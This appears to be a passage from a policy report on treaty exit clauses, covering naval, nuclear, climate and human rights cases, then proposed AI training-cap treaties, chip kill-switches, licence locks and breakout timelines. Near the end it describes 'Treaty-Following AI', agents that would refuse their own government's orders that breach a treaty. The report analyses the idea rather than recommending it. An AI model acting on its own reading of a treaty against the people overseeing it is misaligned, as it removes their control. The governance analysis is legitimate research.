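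Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, almost as late as it could without extending the Washington Naval Treaty beyond 1936. It wanted the same upper limit on its navy as Britain and the US. They refused at the London conference that followed, and Japan walked out in January 1936. It was already designing the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built, but did not start construction until November 1937, after the treaty had ended. The two years' notice gave the others a clear warning, and the US began building new battleships at about the same time as Japan.

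In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the US and Japan also limited their smaller warships, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. British planners feared that the French and Italian fleets would grow while theirs could not. Article 21, the "escalator" clause, therefore let a party exceed its own limit if it believed that new ships built by a country outside these limits materially affected its security. The party had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which class of ship and why, and each of them could then add a proportionate amount in the same class.

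Suppose a party has a limit of 150,000 tons of destroyers and needs another 15,000 because a state outside the treaty is building warships. It announces a 10% increase, and a partner with a limit of 100,000 tons may then add 10,000. The ratio between them stays the same, and all other limits remain in force. Without the clause, the first party could only accept the danger or leave the treaty. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

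Britain, the US and France included another escalator clause in their new treaty of 1936, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons each. By early 1938 they suspected that Japan was building larger ones. When Japan refused to assure them that it was not, they invoked the clause and raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had hidden its ships well, and the Yamato displaced about 64,000 tons. An escalator clause lets members respond to an outsider without giving up their agreement, but they can match only the weapons they know about.

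The INF Treaty had no escalator clause. China was not a party, so it could build the missiles the treaty banned. In 2017 the head of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. An escalator clause might have let the US deploy some missiles in Asia while both parties kept the ban in Europe, but it would not have resolved the dispute over Russia's own missile.

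### The exits compared

| Exit | Clause | Notice | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea from the NPT, 2003 | Supreme interests | Three months; North Korea claimed it owed one more day | American threats | Nuclear tests from 2006, then UN sanctions |
| US from the ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | Supreme interests | Six months | Possible missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states | American interceptors from 2004; new Russian weapons announced in 2018 |
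| US from the INF Treaty, 2019 | Supreme interests | Six months, with duties suspended meanwhile | Russia's alleged breach | Both sides deployed missiles of the banned range |
| Five European states from the landmine convention, 2025–26 | Any reason, but no exit takes effect during a war | Six months | Threat from Russia | Poland resumed work on mines; three others plan to acquire them |
| Ukraine's suspension of the landmine convention, 2025 | None allowing suspension | None given | Russia's use of mines | The parties rejected it; Ukraine kept using mines |
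| Japan from the Washington Naval Treaty, 1934 | Fixed minimum term, then exit without reasons | Two years | None required; Japan wanted equal limits | The treaty ended for everyone in 1936, and battleships grew |

North Korea's first notice was the only one after which the state stayed in the treaty, and that took direct talks with the US. The other states had mostly decided to leave before they gave notice. Notice periods also did nothing about what a state had done while still a member. North Korea probably separated undeclared plutonium before March 1993, and Russia, according to the US, tested its missile more than four years before the US gave notice. A longer notice period would not have removed either advantage, but earlier and more thorough inspections might have exposed the plutonium and the test in time.

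## Do ways out weaken compliance and cohesion?

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set emissions targets for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part met their targets, nine of them with the help of emission credits from elsewhere. That perfect record excludes Canada, whose emissions were far above its target when it left the treaty 16 days before the period ended.

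Canada's exit raised Kyoto's compliance rate from about 97% to 100% without helping the climate. A compliance rate counts only members, so it rises whenever a violator leaves. Compliance, continued membership and the ability to act together, for instance by raising money or agreeing on a new limit, are separate outcomes. Most studies measure only one of them, but people often quote such studies as if they had measured all three.

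### How often do states use their ways out?

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports on a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the UN, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. About 70% had a withdrawal clause and 19% had an escape clause. Only 13 agreements (about 6%) had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or fixed end date, so there are very few treaties without a way out to compare with the rest.

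Drafters do seem to think about these clauses. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a default notice period of twelve months, but more than half of the agreements in one sample depart from it (Huysmans and Crombez 2016, *Exit Clauses*). *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) looked at 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where members had stronger incentives to cheat, according to Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. These findings show what negotiators thought would work, but not whether longer notice kept any members from leaving.

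Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member by withdrawal. Many of these withdrawals were administrative. At the International Labour Organization, for example, ratifying a revised convention can automatically end a state's membership of the old one. Helfer also left out treaties without exit clauses, so the count cannot show whether such clauses cause exits.

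States sometimes leave organisations whose founding treaties do not provide for withdrawal. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization around 1950. They all came back within a few years and accepted being treated as if they had only paused their participation.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent rise. The count is based mainly on news reports, so it probably misses some quiet departures from small bodies. About half of the states that left later returned. The US left the UN's cultural organisation, UNESCO, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

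Threats to leave are much more common than departures. According to one calculation that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite, about 90% of these threats go unfulfilled, though the exact figure depends on what counts as a threat. Some of them clearly worked as bargaining. After announcing in 2018 that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, the US obtained better terms on postal charges and withdrew its notice before it took effect.

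Studies disagree on whether demanding organisations drive members out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between strong enforcement and withdrawal. The states that leave tend to be those whose preferences have moved away from other members' or whose power is declining. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild find more withdrawals from organisations with more authority, while Dijkstra and Ghassim find no such relationship.

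### Do ways out bring members in?

The best test comes from trade. Antidumping rules let any WTO member put extra duties on imports that foreign companies sell unusually cheaply, but a government can use this right only if it has passed a domestic law and set up an agency to run investigations. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, compared countries with and without such a law. Those with the law were more likely to join the WTO, agreed to tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

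The causation could run the other way, because a government that already plans to join and cut its tariffs may pass an antidumping law in preparation. Kucik and Reinhardt found that joining does make countries more likely to adopt the law, and they estimated the two decisions together to separate the effects. This correction depends on assumptions about what influences one decision and not the other, which nobody can fully check. The study may also miss some of the protection that returned through the clause, because ordinary tariff figures tend to leave out antidumping duties. Still, it is direct evidence that a way out can accompany deeper commitments, as Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts.

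The evidence from environmental treaties is weaker. Peacock and colleagues examined which of 619 treaties states signed between 2004 and 2014. The odds of a state signing were about ten times higher if the treaty required more than twelve months' notice than if it required exactly twelve. This could mean that states are more willing to join when they expect the others to stay. But only about 2% of the treaties, roughly a dozen, had such long notice periods. In the same test on data from 1994 to 2004, long notice periods were associated with fewer signatures, so these results are a poor basis for choosing a notice period.

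Their data provide more evidence on flexibility inside a treaty. They scored each treaty from 0 to 3 according to whether members could make reservations, use exceptions or modify the treaty later. Each extra point roughly doubled the odds of a signature. However, treaties with more specific environmental duties also attracted more signatures in the same model. This is probably because governments write detailed treaties about problems that many of them already want to solve, which may also explain some of the effect of flexibility.

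Familiar wording also made states more likely to sign. The odds of signing a treaty with a particular notice period were about twice as high for a state that had already signed four such treaties as for a state that had signed only one.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

Negotiators put ways out into agreements they expect to be hard to keep. Suppose 50 treaties are hard to keep, like limits on weapons, and 50 are easy, like promises to share weather data. Forty of the hard treaties and ten of the easy ones have an exit clause. Without an exit clause, members comply with hard treaties 50% of the time and with easy ones 90% of the time. Suppose also that an exit clause raises compliance with any treaty by five percentage points, perhaps because members trust a promise more when they can end it.

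The treaties with exit clauses then have an average compliance rate of (40 × 55 + 10 × 95) / 50 = 63%, and those without average (10 × 50 + 40 × 90) / 50 = 82%. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that exit clauses cut compliance by 19 points, when in this example they always raise it.

The comparison becomes more misleading if some treaties are never agreed. Of the ten hard treaties without an exit clause, perhaps eight would have failed in negotiation because governments feared being trapped. Average compliance among treaties without exit clauses would then rise to 88%, which makes exit clauses look even more harmful, and the data would omit the cooperation that the eight missing treaties would have produced.

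Some evidence suggests that real negotiators behave like those in the example. Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) studied 587 trade agreements in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* and found that deeper ones tend to contain more flexibility. The notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample fit the same pattern. Kucik and Reinhardt avoided part of the problem by comparing countries under the same treaty text, so the treaty's difficulty could not explain the difference between them.

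### Do governments abuse emergency clauses?

Several human rights treaties let a government suspend some rights in an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the emergency must threaten the life of the nation, the measures must go no further than the emergency strictly requires, and the government must notify the other parties. The government can never suspend certain rights, including freedom from torture. If it meets these conditions, it can use this escape clause without compensating the other parties.

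*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) compared derogations with declared states of emergency around the world from 1976 to 2007. Stable democracies, and countries whose courts can check the executive, were the most likely to derogate. If governments mostly used the clause as cover for repression, one would expect dictatorships to use it most. The paper argues that these democracies and countries with strong courts need legal cover because voters and judges could otherwise punish their governments, while a government that fears neither can ignore the treaty without filing anything. It also identifies a group of "serial derogators" that repeatedly renewed their suspensions, which is hard to reconcile with a temporary emergency.

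The study explains which governments file notices, but it cannot show whether they needed to suspend the rights, or how much worse they would have behaved without the clause. A domestic court can supply some of the missing control, as happened in the UK. After the attacks of September 2001, the UK derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 its highest court ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory, and the government withdrew the derogation the following year.

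Governments can also restrict rights without using the clause. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, only ten of the 47 members of the Council of Europe notified a derogation, although lockdowns were common across the continent. Most of the others held that the convention's ordinary limits already allowed their measures. A low number of notices can therefore mean either that governments are showing restraint or that they are restricting rights by other means.

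### What happens when players can walk away?

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who gets an exit. In a typical public-goods game, each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player earns the most by keeping their own money and taking a share of what the others put in.

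Nosenzo and Tufano (2017), in *The effect of voluntary participation on cooperation*, found that the option to leave a partnership raised contributions in a single-round game because players could use it as a threat against free-riders. Letting players choose whether to enter had little effect.

An exit option might also lead a group's most cooperative members to leave, but experiments have had mixed results. In a 1984 experiment by Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons, players who cooperated were more willing to stay than those who did not, even when leaving would have paid them more. In a 1999 experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, where players could pay to switch groups, the cooperative ones kept moving away from free-riders, who kept following them. The results may differ because players in the second experiment had a better group to move to.

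Most players in such experiments are students with small sums at stake. A more serious difference from climate treaties is that a player who walks away usually loses any share of the pot, whereas a state that leaves a treaty still shares in its benefits. The state therefore loses less by carrying out a threat to leave, and its departure punishes no particular member. The experiments more closely resemble agreements that share something valuable only among members.

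### Does one exit lead to others?

One state's withdrawal usually does not lead others to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most withdrawals involve one state with its own complaint about one organisation. The exceptions tend to follow the departure of a powerful member. After the UK left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states had left by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. Losing a large contributor gave each remaining member more reason to leave.

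Exits close together can also have a common cause. The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investments in energy, and as Huikuri (2023) notes, it goes on protecting existing ones for 20 years after a state leaves. This is among the strictest exit rules, yet Italy gave notice at the end of 2014, officially to save its membership contributions. France, Germany and Poland left in 2023, and Spain, the UK and the EU in 2025. These later leavers all worried that the treaty let fossil fuel companies sue over climate policy. It is hard to say how many would have left even if the others had stayed.

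The Paris Agreement of 2015 offers a cleaner test, because its most powerful member has left twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017. The agreement barred members from giving notice during its first three years and then required another twelve months, so the US did not leave until November 2020. No other member followed, and Nicaragua and Syria joined in the months after the announcement. The US returned in February 2021, gave notice again in January 2025 and left a year later. No other member had left by then. About two weeks after Trump ordered the US out of the World Health Organization in 2025, Argentina announced that it would leave that body too, but it did not do the same with the Paris Agreement that year.

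The small number of withdrawals from the Paris Agreement is only partly reassuring. Each member chooses its own contribution, so a government that wants to do less can set a weak target and stay, and few had anything to gain by leaving. The Kyoto Protocol had binding targets, and most of its decline came from countries that stayed in the treaty but refused new targets, so a count of withdrawals would miss it. Canada was the only country to withdraw. Its environment minister said in 2011 that meeting its target would cost about C$14 billion. Japan and Russia had already said that they would not accept targets for the next period, and New Zealand later did the same.

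In late 2016, South Africa, Burundi and Gambia gave notice within about a month that they would leave the International Criminal Court, which then looked close to collapse. Only Burundi left. Gambia withdrew its notice after its president lost an election, and South Africa did the same after a court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval. The twelve-month notice period gave both countries time to change course.

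The Philippines left the court in 2019, and Hungary gave notice in June 2025. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger jointly announced that September that they were leaving. These three military governments seem to have coordinated, and they had already left the West African regional bloc together. The motives otherwise differed. Burundi and the Philippines left after the prosecutor had begun examining killings there, while Hungary had just hosted Israel's prime minister, whom it had a duty to arrest. Leaving did not fully protect anyone, because the court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member. The Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025.

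Members that stay in the International Criminal Court but refuse to make arrests have arguably harmed it more than members that left. South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave the country in 2015 despite a warrant for his arrest, and Mongolia received Vladimir Putin in 2024 without arresting him.

### Can the remaining members still act together?

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They compared the risk that an organisation would die after losing members with the risk for others. On average, withdrawals made no clear difference. The loss of a founding member raised the risk, while the loss of an economically powerful one went with a better chance of survival, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back.

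The study treats the lack of a statistically significant effect as support for the view that there is no effect. This reading is generous because organisations rarely die and a modest effect could be hard to detect. The result for powerful members may also be partly due to their belonging to large, well-funded organisations that would have survived anyway.

Survival is also a low standard. The study counts an organisation as dead if its membership falls below three, it dissolves its secretariat, or it holds no full meeting for ten years. By this measure, the League of Nations survived throughout the Second World War, even though it had been created to prevent such a war and its membership fell from a peak of 58 to 23 by the time it was dissolved in 1946.

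Evidence on joint action itself is mostly anecdotal. After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, public support for integration rose in other member states. In 2017 Trump stopped US payments to the UN's main climate fund, which had received $1 billion of the $3 billion the US had promised. The Paris Agreement kept its other members but lost much of that money. The members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, four months after the US gave notice that it would leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the treaty might not have been possible if the US had stayed in the negotiations, though they also expect the organization to shrink without American funding.

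States that leave seem to find later cooperation harder. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas review research by Schmidt, which finds that other members ratify fewer treaties with these states in the following years. They also cite a study by Bakaki and Böhmelt, in which states that left economic organisations were less likely to make trade agreements the year after. Some of these governments may simply have lost interest in treaties and left for that reason.

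### How much of this carries over to AI?

The trade evidence is most useful for predicting whether governments would join an AI agreement. A government unsure what it will need in five years has much the same reason to want an escape clause in a training cap as in a tariff agreement. The evidence is less useful for predicting what happens after governments join, because a government can lift an antidumping duty but would keep any model it trained while its obligations were suspended. An escape clause might bring two more states into the ten-state training pact, but one use of it could undo more than those two had contributed.

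Human rights derogations are a poor guide to how other members would respond if one suspended the training cap. When the UK detained suspects without trial, Norway was no less safe and had no reason to do the same. A member that suspended the training cap would alarm the other nine at once.

The study of derogations suggests that governments that answer to courts and voters would use an AI escape clause openly. But judges rarely see plans for a military training run, so even these governments would be under less pressure to file a notice. The official record could then make the most open members look the least reliable, because it would list only the suspensions that members had reported.

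The low rate of contagion comes mostly from bodies with dozens of members, where the average departure hardly matters. In the training pact, two or three states might host nearly all the leading developers, and they would probably also be founders. The industrial development organisation after Britain left it and the organisations that lost a founder are closer comparisons, but there are few of them and none restrained a race.

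All these studies cover treaties or the organisations they create. Nobody seems to have collected comparable data on political declarations, where a government can stop complying without announcing anything. Some company pledges, like OpenAI's provision on competitors, make contagion explicit, so a researcher would not need statistics to establish that one company's conduct can affect another's.

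## How could a state leave an AI treaty without setting off a race?

When a leading state leaves a treaty that limits AI training, the other members have to guess what it will build next. Their guess depends on how much warning they get and whether the departing state keeps its chips. Two proposals examine these exit terms in some detail and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

### Leaving without the chips

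Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, the US and China would lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. About 30 models had exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the ban would stop frontier training. Members would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspectors. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and an Executive Council,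 at first just the US and China, would supervise that body by consensus.

Article XV of this draft covers withdrawal and first makes the treaty unlimited in duration. The drafters think the halt may have to last decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have had years of success with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and governments can control misuse. These conditions appear only in the commentary, so in practice the halt would last until the US and China both agreed to lift it.

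The second paragraph of Article XV is a supreme-interests clause with standard wording, and it requires a departing member to give the technical body 12 months' notice. Unlike the NPT's clause, it does not require the member to state which extraordinary events led it to withdraw.

The third paragraph requires the departing state, during the 12 months, to help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. The state must either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory, under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they could readily find. It also goes further than France's 2004 proposal for the NPT, because it covers chips that the state designed and made itself.

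Finally, a state that has left remains exposed to the treaty's enforcement measures if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

### Is that still a right to leave?

A treaty can probably require a state to give up its chips when it leaves, since states can legally agree on whatever terms of withdrawal they like. But suppose a small member has 2,000 chips that run existing models for its hospitals and tax office. It wants to leave because it dislikes having foreign inspectors near its government networks, and it has no plans to train new models. Under Article XV, it would lose all 2,000 chips, while a neighbour that stayed would keep its own. The small state could then do much less with AI than it could as a member.

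Scher and colleagues accept that a state leaving the treaty would forgo the right to AI infrastructure. They want barriers to withdrawal because if one state left to race, others might follow. They would also allow no one to have large numbers of AI chips without monitoring. By default, members would not sell chips to non-parties, so a state that left would be in roughly the same position as if it had never joined. This is consistent if one accepts that an unmonitored cluster could lead to human extinction. But a government that doubts the danger will see that it would lose its chips if it joined and later left.

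One clear advantage of the clause is that it lets other states see why a state is leaving. A state that ships out its chips on schedule cannot be leaving to race. If it gives notice and then turns the inspectors away, the others can infer that it intends to race, perhaps 11 months before the treaty stops binding it.

Article XV works worst in the case that supreme-interests clauses are meant for. If the US came to believe that China was hiding a large training run and decided to withdraw, it would have to give up its chips just when it most feared falling behind. A surprise inspection might settle whether the run existed, but the draft requires consensus in the Executive Council, so China could block it. The US would then have more reason to break the treaty than to leave it lawfully. The clause could therefore work for a small member but fail for the US and China, the two states that matter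 most.

Article XV does not say whether a departing council member keeps its vote, so it is also unclear who would approve where that member's chips go. A shorter version, *Article XV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves the approval to a single international agency, which avoids the problem if neither country can control the agency.

The drafters write that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and give North Korea as an example. One of them has since admitted to having little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms and expects governments to negotiate them at length.

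### Members who cannot vote on changes

Ordinary members may need the right to withdraw more than the US and China do, because those two countries can amend the treaty without the other members' consent. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The other members receive an explanation and can suggest amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. They also attend a review conference every three years, but it only assesses how the treaty is working. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, by contrast, an amendment would bind only the members that accepted it.

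The technical body can change many definitions and limits without an amendment, unless a Council member vetoes the change. For instance, Scher and colleagues say the limit for unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 H100s, about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, to eight. If Brazil had joined and the limit fell, Brazil would have to find every laboratory with ten H100s and monitor those chips. It would have no vote on the change, and it could refuse only by leaving the treaty and giving up all its clusters.

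The drafters want few governments to have to agree because AI changes quickly, and they expect the Council to admit other states with leverage over AI. They also like that consensus makes the limits hard to loosen, but it makes them just as hard to tighten. According to MIRI, the technical body's director-general can change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If better methods made runs of 10<sup>23</sup> operations dangerous and China refused to approve a lower limit, the old limit would return after 30 days, and the US would have to accept it or leave the treaty.

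### A treaty that ends by itself

Finke wants to reduce the number of states that wish to leave. A state may want to be free of a cap because the cap has done its job, or because its own situation has changed while the danger remains. He argues that drafters should make the first case more likely and the second less likely, so he focuses mostly on how the cap would end for everyone.

His agreement, among NATO's members and China, would run for five years. During that time a new organisation would propose "relaxation conditions", tests that the world must meet before the limit on training rises in steps. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would then have to agree on the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

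Finke leaves the conditions for raising the cap to a later body because nobody can write good ones yet. One candidate is a test in which paid attackers try to make a model produce harmful output. In the trial he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the private trial would have raised the cap based on a result that public testing soon overturned. Another candidate is a period without serious AI incidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A third is the creation of a single global AI project, but any state essential to the project could keep the cap in place by staying out.

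The fixed term has a weakness that Finke recognises. If companies expect the cap to lapse, they will spend its last year preparing, and they know exactly when to lobby. A government that wants to race could also wait until the fifth year, refuse the proposed conditions and then refuse the extension, and the agreement would presumably end. Finke suggests letting a subset of the members make the decision if full agreement looks too unlikely. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the halt continues by default, and the US or China alone could keep it going indefinitely. Which design a government prefers probably depends on whether it is more afraid of a cap that ends too early or one that never ends.

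### Why four months?

A member could also leave Finke's agreement early, after extraordinary events, by giving four months' notice. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a non-party that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts putting up a building to house them. The fastest such construction so far took four months. If the non-party matched that pace and the members gave notice on the day construction began, they would be free to exceed the cap just as the non-party was ready to train.

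Under a 12-month notice period, the outsider could train for eight months while the members were still bound. Chinese models have trailed American ones by slightly less, an average of seven months, according to figures Finke cites. If the members noticed only when the building was half finished, they would fall two months behind under the shorter notice period and ten months behind under the longer one.

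But four months is an extreme case. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, finds that sites have taken between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity. These sites are much larger than the scenario requires, but they are American, and a country that was recently far behind would probably build more slowly than xAI. Epoch AI relies partly on satellite images, which treaty members could also use to watch a site being built. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict an outsider's growth. If they can, they could safely accept a longer notice period.

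He also compares his four-month notice period with those in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, where it falls at the 28th percentile. Koremenos and Nau found that notice periods are longer where cheating is more tempting. Finke goes against this pattern because a member must wait out his notice period while an outsider catches up. Article XV needs a longer period, 12 months, because it gives the other members time to deal with the one that is leaving.

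Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could build frontier AI. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But any party could end that treaty from 1936, so it is a precedent for a fixed term without early exit, not for a permanent ban on withdrawal.

### What a leaver could build

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their theoretical speed, would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The table scales up that estimate to show how much depends on the chips a state has. It compares a state that keeps one large data centre, a state that gives up its declared chips but has hidden 1,000, and a state that has none and must buy them. The last column uses lead times from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

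| Time after leaving | Keeps 100,000 H100s | Has hidden 1,000 H100s | Has none, but others will sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 1,000 times the draft's ban | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the ban | A little rented computing; a large chip order has not arrived |
| 12 months | 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Up to $1 billion of chips; at best one new data centre |

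A state with the large data centre would pass the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours, so a notice period of any length would make little difference once the state was free to start. The hidden chips are less dangerous but harder to deal with, because a state could use them whether or not it left. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

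A state with no chips would be much worse off than the last column suggests, because the other members would refuse to sell to it and it would need its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years, and the leaver would have given up its advanced equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build AI infrastructure if all existing chips and factories were gone. A leaver cut off from suppliers would be in a similar position. However, smugglers could help it, and Article XV does not expressly require it to give up its buildings and power supply.

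The other members' options during the notice period also depend on whether the departing state keeps its chips. If the US left on Finke's terms and kept all its chips, China would probably give notice the same week. The US would then have no head start, but four months later both countries would be free to race, training with all the chips they owned.

A longer notice period would give diplomats more time to prevent a race, but it would also give both sides more time to build data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site would grow by about half in four months and more than triple in 12. If the treaty capped only training, a year's notice could delay the race and make it bigger. The MIRI draft accounts for this risk by providing that its Executive Council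 may limit how many AI chips members produce each year.

If the departing state gives up its chips, the extra months help the remaining members. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days after it enters into force to find and consolidate their chips, so four months might be enough to remove chips that inspectors already monitor. Chip-making equipment would probably take longer to remove, and the remaining members would want time to search for hidden clusters. They would also have less reason to leave too, because they would lose their own chips. A chain of lawful exits would therefore leave fewer states able to race.

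### Making breakout physically difficult

All this assumes that the departing state hands over its chips. Scher and colleagues describe three ways to make the handover matter less, though their draft includes none of them.

The US and China could install switches inside each other's clusters that would permanently shut down the chips. China could then disable American chips on the day the US gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. But China could also do this during a trade dispute, even if American banks and hospitals relied on those chips. A hacker who gained access to the switch could do the same. Fear of retaliation might restrain both governments, but in a serious crisis each would worry that the other was about to use its switch, and would have a reason to use its own first.

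Alternatively, manufacturers could fit new AI chips with locks that stop them working unless several members keep renewing their licences. Suppose there are ten members, and each 30-day licence needs approval from six. If the others refused to renew a departing state's licences, its chips would stop working within 30 days. No single member could shut down a rival's chips this way, but six members that left together could keep licensing one another. Chips made before the scheme began would have no locks unless retrofitted.

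Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew. While in the treaty, the owner would have to trust the host with its data, and the other members would have to trust the host to act if the owner left. A host that depended on American protection might hesitate to seize an American data centre.

Of these, only moving data centres abroad needs no new technology. Today's chips have limited security, so monitoring them would at first require inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and others that robust controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate, so they still expected development to take two to five years. Deploying the controls could take another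 four years if it meant waiting for new chips, or one to two if engineers could retrofit chips that inspectors were already tracking. On these estimates, the controls might be in use sometime between late 2028 and 2034.

Even that estimate may be too optimistic for a withdrawal, because it assumes a government that might tamper with the chips secretly but would face major consequences if caught. A state that has openly left has less reason to hide its tampering, and its engineers can spend months working on the locks with the chips in hand.

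### Treaties with less to escape from

A treaty could also include terms that fewer states would want to abandon. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty that would allow large training runs under supervision. Above a computing threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A government whose companies passed would have little reason to leave. If a company failed, its government would object to a single audit, and the company might be able to fix the problem.

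Much would depend on which institute did the auditing. Scholefield and colleagues report that some tests need such deep access and high security clearance that only an institute in the developer's own country may be able to run them. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. A government that wanted to race could press its own institute to pass a dangerous model, and would never have to give notice of withdrawal.

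Under other proposals in their review, countries that left would lose benefits. In one, by Trager and others, an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. In another, by Tolga Bilge, a joint laboratory would develop models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A country that left would lose export markets under the first proposal and its place in the laboratory under the second, although its scientists would keep what they had learned there.

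A framework convention with optional protocols would let a state leave in part. When Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, it stayed in the parent UN climate convention. A state that left a protocol on training limits could likewise keep reporting incidents and attending meetings, which would make it easier to return. But it could still start a huge training run the next day. Putting the duty to register chips in the convention itself would help more, because inspectors could then keep counting the chips of a state that had left only the protocol.

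A more speculative idea is to make AI systems refuse to break the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, that would obey their government except where an order breached a designated treaty. If a government gave notice and told such agents to begin a forbidden run the next morning, they would refuse until the notice period ended, even with no inspector present, and then help with the run. If the designated treaty had a clause like Article XIV, the agents might also begin to apply an amendment as soon as the US and China adopted it, even if their own government objected.

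Some of the techniques exist. AI companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model trained partly on the laws of war. But Scher and colleagues argue that current training does not produce agents that reliably behave as intended. A government could also give a task the treaty forbids to ordinary agents or to people, so other states would still need a way to check what it was using. *Treaty-Following AI* says its claims hold only if such problems are solved, and it covers only agents that states deploy, although private companies do most frontier training.

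A supreme-interests clause would be particularly hard for these agents to apply. Because the clause lets each state judge for itself whether extraordinary events have occurred, an agent that followed the treaty faithfully would normally have to take its government's word that they had.

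## Should one member be allowed to act alone against a suspected violator?

Scher and colleagues' draft lets each member decide for itself whether to use force to stop a state that keeps its chips and starts a forbidden training run. Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", is probably the clearest independent-action clause in any AI proposal.

Under Article XII, any member may act without anyone's permission once there is "credible evidence" that a state, a company or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, or imminently intends to. The target may be a fellow member or a state that never joined. The acting member should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it can skip them in an emergency. It may then sabotage the project through computer networks, seize chips or destroy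 hardware by military action. Its actions must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not use them to take territory or change a government.

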